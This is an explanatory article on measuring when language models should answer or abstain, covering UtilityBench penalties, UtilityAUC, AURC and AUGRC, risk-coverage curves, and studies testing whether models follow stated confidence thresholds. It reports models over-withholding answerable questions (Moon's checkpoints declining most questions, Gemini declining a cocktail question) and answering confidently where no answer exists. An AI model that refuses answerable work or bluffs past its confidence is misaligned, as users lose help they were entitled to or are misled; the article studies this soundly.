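To set the penalty for a wrong answer to each question, Lei and colleagues had language models compare the questions four at a time. In each set, the models picked the question where a wrong answer would do the most harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it, and the one where it would do the least. Lei and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these choices and scaled the results so that the median penalty was 2. The penalties range from 0.07 to 105. The penalty is 14.56 for a question about the best treatment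 for a woman's hand tremors and 0.91 for one about the body symmetry of an obscure species.

The headline measure, UtilityAUC, also takes a system's confidence into account. The calculation has four steps:

1. Rank the system's responses from most to least confident.
2. Keep the top k responses, replace the rest with abstentions and work out the average score.
3. Repeat for every k from zero to all the questions, and plot the averages as a curve.
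4. Take the area under the curve and rescale it so that the worst possible result is 0 and the best is 1.

A serious mistake made with high confidence counts at almost every k, so it lowers the area more than the same mistake made with low confidence. Two systems with equal accuracy can therefore have different areas, either because their errors differ in seriousness or because one assigned lower confidence to its worst errors.

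### Results for 20 models

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models at their lowest reasoning settings. Three Gemini Flash models took the top places, led by Gemini 3.6 Flash at 0.823. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on answerable questions, 75%, but scored only 0.730. The published rates show how the two models differed:

| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: right | 62% | 75% |
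| Answerable questions: wrong | 16% | 22% |
| Answerable questions: abstained | 23% | 3% |
| Unanswerable questions: answered anyway | 8% | 38% |

The dataset classes the tremor question as unanswerable because the question gives no diagnosis. Sol recommended propranolol and lost 14.56 points, while Gemini abstained and gained 1. But Gemini also declined to say what two drinks had in common, although the text it was given described both as cocktails.

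Gemini's lead comes more from abstaining often than from abstaining where errors matter most. If every wrong answer carried the same penalty, Gemini would still have the higher average score at any penalty above about 0.66. Lei and colleagues observe that each model's tendency to abstain stayed broadly stable across subjects, whether the penalty for errors was low or high.

They also gave four models more room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose in every case and proper abstention fell in every case:

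| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (off to high) | 61% → 77% | 79% → 63% | 0.699 → 0.732 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58% → 76% | 86% → 68% | 0.727 → 0.729 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 68% → 75% | 85% → 76% | 0.768 → 0.767 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60% → 74% | 82% → 58% | 0.748 → 0.691 |

More reasoning helped these models solve problems, but it also made them more likely to produce an answer where none existed. For three of the four, the overall result barely changed or got worse. AA-Omniscience shows a similar pattern, with Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate at 4% with medium reasoning and 11% with high. UtilityBench includes none of the strongest models now available, so the pattern may not hold for them.

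### How far to trust UtilityBench's choices

The costs come from language models' opinions. To check them against people's, Lei and colleagues had 25 master's and doctoral students compare 1,500 of the questions in the same way. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean identical order. This is reasonable support for the order of the costs, at least as students see it, but little evidence for their size, because squaring every cost would make the worst errors count far more without changing the order or the correlation.

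Another weakness is that the sizes reflect how consistently judges pick one error as worse, rather than how much more harm it does. In the statistical model, a cost ratio of 10 between two questions means that judges comparing them would pick the first as worse about ten times as often as the second. If every judge agreed that one error was slightly worse than another, the method could assign it a far higher cost.

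The 2-point penalty for abstaining causes a different problem, because it brings back the reward for guessing that error penalties are meant to remove. The median penalty for a wrong answer is also 2, so the threshold is zero or less for half of these penalties. If a system knows that a question in that half has an answer, it scores at least as well by answering wrongly as by abstaining. On the cocktail question, Gemini lost 2 points for abstaining and would have lost only 1.07 for a wrong answer.

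In practice the incentive is weaker, because a system often can't tell whether a question has an answer. Let q be the probability that it has one. Abstaining is then worth (1 − q) − q × C on average, and answering pays when:

p ≥ 1 − q × (1 + C) / (1 + L)

At L = 2, C = 2 and q = 50%, the threshold is 50% instead of zero. Since p cannot exceed q, a system should then answer only if it is certain of being right whenever an answer exists. As systems get better at recognizing answerable questions, they again have an incentive to guess on those with a low penalty for wrong answers.

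Lei and colleagues tested how the ranking depends on the penalty. The order changed little between 0.5 and 4, more from 8, and substantially from 16, with bolder models such as GPT-5.6 Sol moving up. The ranking of these 20 models is therefore fairly robust near the chosen value. The test kept the models' responses fixed, so it does not show how developers would train new models to suit the score.

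UtilityAUC also needs confidence scores, and the 20-model comparison used only two values, 1 for any answer and 0 for any abstention. All of a model's answers then tie, so the comparison cannot reward a model for being less sure of its worst errors. Before rescaling, the area depends on just two properties of the model: its average score M and the share of questions it answers, a. Always abstaining averages −0.5 on this benchmark, and the area works out as:

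area = M − (a / 2) × (M + 0.5)

If two models have the same average score of 0.2, but one answers 40% of the questions and the other 70%, their areas are 0.06 and −0.045 respectively. The more cautious model ranks higher even though both are equally useful by the benchmark's own point values. In a smaller test of 3,000 questions, Lei and colleagues asked five models to state their confidence as a percentage, and UtilityAUC rose by 0.03 to 0.065. These percentages contain information that the main comparison discards. The average score M would be easier to interpret when comparing the 20 models.

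### When nobody knows the right price

All these scores must set how much an error counts relative to an abstention, and the right value is rarely obvious. Lei and colleagues concede that the penalties for errors and for abstaining both vary in real use. The same wrong answer about a medicine may be harmless to a pharmacist and dangerous to a patient.

Leaving out the penalty for errors does not solve this, because ranking by accuracy sets the penalty at zero. Ranking by the number of errors is equivalent to letting the penalty grow without limit. Stating the penalty lets readers disagree with it. A test can also include it in the instructions so that the system can use it to determine when to abstain, though models may not follow such instructions.

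Evaluators can avoid choosing a single penalty for wrong answers by reporting results at several. Readers can then use the column closest to their own situation, and those who want every possible cut-off can plot selective risk against coverage. For two systems, it is often enough to report the penalty at which their ranking reverses. A reader choosing between Systems A and B only has to decide whether a wrong answer does more than about 15% as much harm as a right one does good. They need a more exact estimate only if theirs is close to that figure.

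The people who will use a system can also help set the penalty for a wrong answer. One way is to ask them how confident the system should be before it answers, then convert that confidence t into a penalty L = t/(1 − t). The penalty rises steeply at the high end, from 9 at 90% to 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. Few people can say reliably whether they want 95% or 99%, so it helps to ask also how many right answers would make up for one wrong one, and to revisit both questions if the replies imply different penalties.

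An organization that records its costs can use them to calculate L, the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose each abstention at a help desk leads to a $6 phone call, a right answer costs nothing, and a wrong answer leads to $30 in calls and refunds. Compared with abstaining, a right answer saves $6 and a wrong one loses $24, so L is 24/6, or 4, and the system should answer when it is more than 80% likely to be right. L already accounts for the cost of the phone call, so a separate charge for abstentions would count it twice.

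## Measuring the trade-off across every cut-off

Systems A, B and C could be one system with three settings. Suppose System A attaches a confidence score to each of its 100 answers, and an operator withholds every answer that scores below a cut-off. Having no cut-off gives System A, a moderate cut-off withholds 30 answers and gives System B, and a strict one withholds 90 and gives System C. The coverage and selective risk at each setting form its operating point, which is 100% and 40% for System A, 70% and 20% for B, and 10% and 0% for C. Plotting the operating points for every cut-off, with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical axis, gives a risk-coverage curve.

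El-Yaniv and Wiener named the risk-coverage trade-off in 2010. Their curve shows the best combinations of risk and coverage that any learning method could achieve on a given problem, whereas the curves commonly used today describe a single system. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv drew such curves for trained image classifiers by varying the cut-off on each classifier's confidence.

They also found that the curve depends on which confidence score is used. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they tried two scores with the same type of classifier. The first was the probability the classifier gave to its top category, and the second was how steady its output stayed over repeated runs with random parts of the network disabled. At 60% coverage, 10% of the answers were wrong with the first score and more than 20% were wrong with the second.

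Only the order of the scores affects the curve. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so a good curve doesn't mean that a score cut-off of 0.75 gives an answer threshold of 75%.

### The area under the curve

To compare whole curves with one number, evaluators use the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. Rank a system's N answers from most to least confident, and let R_k be the selective risk when the system gives only the top k. Then:

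AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + ... + R_N) / N

Lower is better. If the confidence scores are random, AURC equals the system's overall error rate on average. Take five answers that, in order of confidence, are right, wrong, right, right and wrong:

| Answers given | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last answer added | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Errors so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
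| Selective risk | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/5 |

The five risks average about 30%. A stricter cut-off can raise the risk, which doubles from 25% to 50% when the number of answers falls from four to two.

If the first error moves up one place, so that the most confident answer is wrong and the second is right, the risk when only the top answer is given rises from 0 to 1. The other four risks stay the same, and AURC rises to about 0.50. Moving the other error from fifth to fourth instead would raise AURC by only 0.05.

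### Confident errors and AUGRC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives far too much weight to confident errors. An error counts at every cut-off that includes it, and it counts most when the system gives few other answers. In a test with 1,000 answers ranked by confidence, an error in the top-ranked answer adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking.

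A system can become more accurate and better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, yet still get a worse AURC. Traub and colleagues found this when they compared two methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures. The method that was better on both counts had the worse AURC because of a few of its most confident errors, out of 446. The pictures behind those few errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so some of the answers counted as errors may have been right.

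Their replacement is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. Generalized risk divides the errors by all N questions instead of by the answers given, so it is the share of all questions that end in a wrong answer. In the five-answer example, generalized risk is 0, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5 at successive cut-offs, which averages 0.20. Moving the first error up one place raises the average to 0.24. Moving any error up one place adds the same 1/N².

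AUGRC also has a formula in terms of accuracy, a, and ranking quality, Q. Q, usually called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

AUGRC = (1 − Q) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

In the example, a is 0.6. A right answer outranks a wrong one in 4 of the 6 possible pairs, so Q is 4/6 and the formula gives 0.16. After the swap, Q is 3/6 and the formula gives 0.20. Both results are 0.04 below the plain averages because the formula treats the curve as a continuous line that starts at zero. The gap equals the error rate divided by 2N, so it is negligible in a test with hundreds of answers.

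AUGRC is the chance that a randomly chosen answer is wrong but still passes a cut-off set at the confidence of another randomly chosen answer.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence methods on six image datasets. Switching the measure from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets. The choice of measure therefore matters in practice, but this result does not show which ranking is more useful.

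### What AURC's defenders can answer

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected selective risk when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. Selective risk measures how often the answers a system gives are wrong, which is what matters to a person who receives one.

There is also a reason for AURC to weight confident errors heavily. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) train language models to reduce AURC directly. They point out that confident answers are the most likely to remain as the cut-off gets stricter. An error among the most confident answers is therefore a serious fault in a system meant to answer only when it is nearly certain.

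AUGRC is weak at low coverage. If a system answers 1% of questions and gets them all wrong, its generalized risk is only 1%, while its selective risk is 100%.

An older argument for AURC over AUROC also supports AUGRC. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, recommended AURC for comparing models of different accuracy. They took an image classifier's results on 10,000 pictures and counted 300 of its least confident right answers as wrong. This can't improve the classifier at any cut-off, yet AUROC rose from 93.7% to 98.1%, because the new errors were all at the bottom of the ranking. AURC correctly got worse, going from 0.438% to 0.605%. The AUGRC formula also gives a worse result, about 0.43% instead of 0.39%.

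AUGRC seems the safer choice for ranking methods when the test is small or the labels are doubtful, because a single mislabelled item can distort it less. AURC is more informative about strict cut-offs, provided someone has checked the labels of the most confident errors. Both treat every error as equally harmful. Lei and colleagues prove that two systems can have the same risk-coverage curve and still differ in how much harm their errors do, which is why UtilityAUC sets the harm of an error separately for each question.

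### Small tests and different conventions

An area calculated from a test set is only an estimate of the area the system would have on unlimited data. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that with unlimited data AURC is an error rate in which each error has a weight of:

−ln(1 − G)

Here G is the share of answers whose confidence is no higher than the wrong answer's. An error in the middle of the confidence ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the edge of the top 1% has a weight of 4.6. The weights average 1 over all answers, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with more weight on confident mistakes and less on unconfident ones.

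A finite test gives only an estimate of G. Zhou and colleagues show that the usual average of selective risks is generally biased but approaches the true area as the test grows. They also analyse a second estimate, which replaces G with r/(N + 1), where r is the answer's rank counted from the least confident. For the five-answer example, this gives 0.26 before the swap and 0.39 after, instead of 0.30 and 0.50. With 1,000 answers, the average weights under the two methods differ by only about 0.3%.

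Papers also calculate the area in different ways. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests abstention in scientific reasoning, joins the points with straight lines and takes the area beneath them. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, also divide this area by the width of the range the points cover. The original five answers score 0.30 as a plain average, 0.26 by the first method and 0.32 by the second. Areas from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same method.

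### The two figures a deployer uses

Someone running a system has to choose one cut-off, so an average over all of them is of limited use. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out two versions of the choice:

- **Risk at a fixed coverage.** The operator needs the system to answer at least a certain share of questions and wants the fewest errors among those answers.
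- **Coverage at a fixed risk.** The operator can accept a certain error rate and wants as many answers as possible within it.

The first version suits a help desk whose staff can handle only 20% of the questions, so the system must answer the other 80%. The second version suits an organization with a firm limit on errors, such as the 2% in El-Yaniv and Wiener's example.

Coverage at a fixed risk can change abruptly when the risk limit changes. In the original five-answer example, a limit of 25% allows four answers, but a limit of 20% allows only one, because the risk is above 20% for any larger number of answers. Risk at a fixed coverage is usually steadier, and researchers often report it at several coverage levels. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

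Two systems can have equal areas and still differ greatly in these figures. Consider two more imaginary systems, each with 10 answers ranked by confidence:

| | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in order of confidence | 1 right, 1 wrong, 8 right | 3 right, 2 wrong, 5 right |
| AURC | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| AUGRC | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Risk at 30% coverage | 33% | 0% |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 12.5% | 25% |
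| Highest coverage with no errors | 10% | 30% |
| Highest coverage with risk of 10% or less | 100% | 30% |

System E is better for an operator who can't accept any errors, and System D is better for one who needs 80% coverage or can accept 10% risk. The two systems have the same AURC. System D has the better AUGRC, which would mislead an operator who can't accept any errors.

Albzour and Lam found a large difference of this kind between two real systems with similar accuracy. They trained image classifiers to tell normal cells from abnormal ones in 917 images from Pap smears, a screening test for cervical cancer. The best single classifier was right 96.6% of the time and a combination of two classifiers 97.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. But when each system's answers were ranked from most to least confident, the first error came after 72.8% of the combination's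 answers and only 18.3% of the single classifier's.

Coverage with no errors is fragile because it depends on the position of a single mistake. The single classifier's first error came after about 168 correct answers, and one relabelled image could move that point a long way. The combination also missed 14 abnormal images, compared with 10 for the single classifier. In cancer screening, such misses may matter more than the total number of errors.

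The same experiment shows that a good ranking doesn't guarantee accurate confidence figures. The combination's AURC was about half that of the single classifier, but its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the single classifier.

### Choosing the cut-off on separate data

Reporting the highest coverage on the test curve that meets a risk limit makes a system look better than it is. Every curve has random ups and downs, and this choice favours a cut-off where the risk happens to be low. On new questions, the risk at the same cut-off will tend to be higher.

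The remedy is to choose the cut-off on one set of labelled questions and measure the results on another. Geifman and El-Yaniv split about 10,000 held-out CIFAR-10 pictures into two halves. They chose cut-offs for six risk limits from 1% to 6% on the first half, then measured the error rate on the second. The rate was higher on the second half in five of the six cases. For the 6% limit, it was 5.3% on the first half and 5.7% on the second.

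All six results stayed within their limits because the method leaves a safety margin. Using separate data would not have ensured this on its own. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, a study of software that identifies molecules, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) warn that a cut-off that just meets the limit on held-out data can exceed it on new data. Cut-offs with a statistical guarantee, covered in a later section, allow for this risk.

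Choosing a cut-off for a fixed coverage, such as 80%, is less prone to this bias because an evaluator can take the highest-scoring 80% of answers without knowing which are right. The main uncertainty is whether the same cut-off will let through 80% of future answers.

### Tied scores and pooled scores

A language model asked for its confidence as a percentage may give "90%" for a large share of its answers. AURC depends on the order of these tied answers, which is arbitrary. If all five answers in the earlier example had the same score, AURC could range from 0.13, with both errors ranked last, to 0.71, with both ranked first.

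*ShiftGuard* solves this by averaging the risk over all possible orders within a tie. For five tied answers with two errors, that gives 0.40, their overall error rate. Breaking ties at random gives the same result on average but adds noise. Neither method gives the operator finer control, because a cut-off can only keep or withhold all the tied answers together. To keep only some, the system would have to choose at random.

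Pooling scores from separately adjusted models can also mix different scales in one ranking. Albzour and Lam trained and tested their classifiers in five rounds, holding out a different fifth of the images each time. In every round, they rescaled the confidence scores to match accuracy on a small separate set, so a score of 0.95 in one round could mean something different from 0.95 in another.

| | Average AURC over the five rounds | AURC after pooling all answers |
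|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 0.0045 | 0.0072 |
| Combination of two | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |

The combination reduced AURC by 52% in the separate rounds and by 72% in the pooled results. Albzour and Lam base their statistical tests on the separate rounds, but the figures for coverage without errors, 18.3% and 72.8%, come from the pooled ranking, so pooling may account for some of the gap between them.

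### Comparing systems at matched coverage

Many systems decide internally whether to answer and don't output a confidence score. Each has only one operating point, so an evaluator can't plot a curve or calculate the area under it.

A system can lower its risk by answering fewer questions, as System C does, so a fair test of which system abstains better needs equal coverage. If only one system has a score, the evaluator adjusts its cut-off until both systems answer the same share of questions, then compares their risks.

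Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, used this approach to test whether language models benefit from special training to abstain. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, with no documents to consult. They compared three kinds of system:

1. Models trained to abstain, by one of three methods. TruthRL, the strongest, rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and gives abstentions a reward in between.
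2. The original models with an external filter. The filter is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is right.
3. Models trained only to answer accurately, with the same kind of filter.

The filters were set to match the coverage of each abstention-trained model. The table gives the average selective risk over the nine combinations of model and question set. The TruthRL row also averages over three versions with different rewards for abstaining.

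| Method that set the coverage | Abstention-trained model | Original model with filter | Accuracy-trained model with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The accuracy-trained models with a filter had the lowest average risk in every row, but their lead over TruthRL was small and uneven. They did better than TruthRL in 17 of the 27 comparisons. Their average advantage of 1.5 percentage points came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where it was about 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points on average.

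Grading errors also limit what we can conclude from such a small gap. The language model that graded the answers disagreed with human graders on 9% of 300 sampled responses, mostly because it rejected correct answers. The rate of disagreement was similar for the different kinds of model, but 100 responses for each kind are too few to rule out a difference of a few percentage points.

In the study, TruthRL beat the original models with a filter because it answered more questions correctly. It was no better than a good filter at choosing what to decline. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original models had answered 84.3% wrongly. The figure was 84.6% for a filter based on agreement among ten sampled answers, and 59.5% for a simpler one based on the probabilities of the words in the answer. By this measure, about 16% of TruthRL's abstentions were over-withholding, since the original models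 had answered those questions correctly.

TruthRL's coverage was also hard to adjust. Retraining the model with a different reward for abstaining changed coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. An operator can add a filter to a TruthRL model, but this can only lower its coverage, because the model produces no answer to the questions it declines. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, the curves for the filtered TruthRL model and the filtered accuracy-trained model largely overlapped on one question set. On the other two, the filtered TruthRL model was sometimes better at low coverage, and the filtered accuracy-trained model was better near the highest coverage TruthRL could reach.

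## Whether models follow a stated threshold

Even when a model decides internally whether to answer, an evaluator can try to influence that decision by stating the error penalty in the question. Kalai and colleagues propose such "open rubric" questions in their *Nature* paper. In one version, the model is told that it should abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. This is equivalent to a penalty of L = 3. When the threshold t is 0, the instruction is never to abstain.

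The argument for stating the penalty is that rankings change with it. System A leads at L = 0, System B at L = 1 and System C at L = 9. If the question doesn't mention the penalty, a model has to use one of these behaviours throughout and will lose to another model at some other penalty. Kalai and colleagues note in their earlier preprint that no single model is then best in general, unless it is always right. A model that adjusts to a stated penalty can answer everything at L = 0, withhold 30 answers at L = 1 and withhold 90 at L = 9, which matches the best of the three systems' scores each time. A model that can answer more questions correctly could still beat it, but it would no longer lose points at one penalty because its caution was suited to another.

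Stating the penalty also makes the test fairer. The test measures whether a model adapts to the stated penalty, so the evaluator doesn't have to prove that 3 is the right one. The drawback, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model could do well on the test and still misjudge how much an error matters in an ordinary conversation.

### Four frontier models under stated rules

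Kalai and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the most capable models when they ran the queries in February 2026. They gave each model the 4,326 SimpleQA questions under thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%, with and without the consistency check. Under the usual prompt, the check had lowered accuracy for all four models. The table gives the scores without the check and then with it.

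| Model | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule not stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the rule was stated, the check improved every score, including those at L = 3 and L = 9, so a developer would have no reason to reject it. Because abstaining is pointless at L = 0, Kalai and colleagues changed the check there to pick the better of two answers. The procedure that gained a point or two of accuracy therefore differs from the one that had lost accuracy before.

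Stating the rule also helped without the check. At L = 1, it raised the four scores by 0.03 to 0.20. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose.

Even so, at L = 3 and L = 9, all four models without the check scored below a system that always abstains. The models had instructions to answer only when they were at least 75% or 90% likely to be right, respectively, but their answers were right less often than that. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence. It could also happen if a model estimated its chances well but didn't compare the estimate with the threshold.

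### What following a threshold requires

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separates three requirements for following a threshold profitably:

1. Abstention is an available reply.
2. The model applies the threshold to a probability of being right.
3. That probability is informative, and the model uses it.

A model that declines to answer nearly every question once a prompt mentions abstaining meets only the first requirement. A model that compares the threshold with the same 95% confidence on every question, whether its answer is right or wrong, meets the first two.

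An outsider can't observe the probability a model uses, but can check whether its decisions are consistent. If the probability for a question stays the same, raising the threshold can only turn an answer into an abstention. A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold and answers it at 90% has therefore broken the rule, whatever its confidence was. A model can also pass this test without following the threshold, for example by always abstaining.

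### Moon's test of small open models

Moon tested 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model), from three training stages of each of four fully open models: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The main comparison used 500 short factual questions and the wording from the *Nature* paper. Half of the prompts also included an instruction to reply with only the answer or "I abstain".

| Abstention rate | No threshold | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
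|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 checkpoints, without the reply line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| 12 checkpoints, with the reply line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, with the reply line | 57% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B, with the reply line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B), with the reply line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a threshold of 75%, the reply line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same change lowered it by 5.5 points, although under the rule a stricter threshold should raise abstention.

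With the reply line, the abstention rate may have stayed flat because it was already 93% and had little room to rise. That can't explain why the rate fell without the line, where it had plenty of room. Moon also tested larger models that abstained less, including Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

Other wording changes affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 75%, two paraphrases of the same rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, with no threshold, produced a rate of 55%. A request to keep the reply to a few words lowered the rate to 9%, so the reply line probably works by naming abstention as an option rather than by shortening replies.

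The consistency test used five thresholds from 50% to 99% and omitted the reply line. On average, the checkpoints declined 13.5% of the questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one. This share ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% and was much higher for the OLMo 3 checkpoints than for the others. Some of these reversals may be noise, and the stated threshold may itself shift a model's confidence, so the shares are not exact failure rates.

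With the reply line, reversals were rare. At t = 50%, the final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions, as a consistent model would if it gave almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being right. When Moon made it answer those 483, it got 32% right, or about 155. This report counts those 155 abstentions as over-withholding.

Moon then told each model the probability that its answer was correct, so the model didn't have to estimate it. The prompt also included the answer and the scoring rule, and asked whether to answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, for example, a model following the rule should answer if t is 50% and abstain if t is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

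The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt described a quiz in the abstract, without an actual question. Some of the models can therefore make the comparison but don't make it when a real answer is involved. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better with a supplied probability, at 0.46 and 0.31, yet the threshold hardly affected how often they abstained in the main test. But Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own estimate as to the supplied one, so a low score for them may not be a failure to apply the threshold.

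### Applying the cut-off outside the model

An operator can apply the threshold instead of relying on the model to follow it. In Moon's version, the model always answers, and the operator then asks it in a separate chat whether its answer is true. The operator rescales the probability the model gives to "true" so that it matches accuracy on labelled questions, and releases the answer only if the rescaled probability exceeds t. Coverage then can't rise as t increases.

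| t | Reply line: coverage and accuracy of answers | External cut-off: coverage and accuracy of answers | Difference in score U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7%, 82% | 46%, 71% | +0.13 |
| 75% | 9%, 84% | 17%, 82% | +0.02 |
| 90% | 8%, 81% | 4%, 89% | +0.06 |

With the reply line, the accuracy of the answers stayed between 81% and 84% at every threshold, as if the models used one fixed standard. That standard was far too strict for t = 50%, where the external cut-off gave the user about 32 right answers and 14 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 6 right and 1 wrong with the reply line. At 75%, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and at 90%, changing the grades of about three replies per checkpoint would erase it.

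These results overstate how well the external cut-off works, because Moon rescaled the probabilities using labels from the same set of questions. When Moon rescaled them on TriviaQA and applied the cut-off to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, it did worse at t = 75% than always abstaining and scored about 0.28 below the reply line. With the two sets swapped, the cut-off remained cautious and beat the reply line at t = 50%. Terven and colleagues likewise found that a filter adjusted on TriviaQA scored below zero on another question set. An external cut-off enforces the threshold, but it needs labelled questions like those that users will ask.

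### RiskEval and the opposite extreme

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test, called RiskEval, on ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions ranged from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam, and the prompt stated penalties of up to 100, the highest of which put the threshold at 99%. Abstention barely changed with the penalty. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

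RiskEval and Moon's study both found that the size of the penalty had little effect on whether models answered. The RiskEval models answered almost everything, while Moon's checkpoints declined almost everything once the prompt included the reply line. An evaluator who looked only at abstention under a high penalty would call the RiskEval models reckless and Moon's checkpoints careful, although neither group adjusted to the size of the penalty.

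Both studies also found that an external cut-off helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17. But all ten models scored below zero, so always abstaining would have been better. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often know their own uncertainty and fail to act on it. These figures support only part of that conclusion, because the stated confidence was inaccurate. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average. On this test, most of the models seem to have failed both the second and third requirements.

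### Confidence does affect abstention

Whether a model abstains is related to its confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured models' confidence on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten as multiple choice, and then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. In all four models they analysed, low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. For GPT-4o, confidence was a far better predictor than question difficulty.

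They also changed confidence directly in one model, Gemma 3 27B, by adding to its internal activity a pattern that distinguishes high-confidence questions from low-confidence ones. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence. About two-thirds of the effect came from a shift in confidence from the abstention option to the real answers.

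In the last part of the study, the prompt stated thresholds from 0 to 100%, and the models abstained more as the threshold rose. In the studies by Moon and by Wang and colleagues, abstention stayed flat. The prompt may partly explain the difference. It told the models to choose an answer, silently rate its probability and compare that with the threshold, and it listed abstaining as another numbered option. It also described abstaining as asking an all-knowing helper for advice, which may have made it more attractive.

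The models still didn't follow the threshold closely. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, at least one always has a 25% or greater chance of being right, so a threshold of 10% never justifies abstaining. The prompt's wording mattered too. Gemma almost never abstained with the original prompt until the threshold reached 80%, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at 100%. Gemma's results therefore show what it can do with a favourable prompt.

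### Training a model to follow the threshold

Developers have tried to train models to follow a stated threshold. One method includes a random threshold with each practice question and rewards the model using the score that matches that threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the threshold barely affected the model's decisions after this training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a detail of the training.

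The usual procedure samples several responses to a question, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the spread of the scores. If half the responses are wrong and half are abstentions, the scores are −1 and 0 when the penalty L is 1, and −9 and 0 when L is 9. Both pairs become −1 and +1 after the division, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It has an effect only when the sample contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which was rare.

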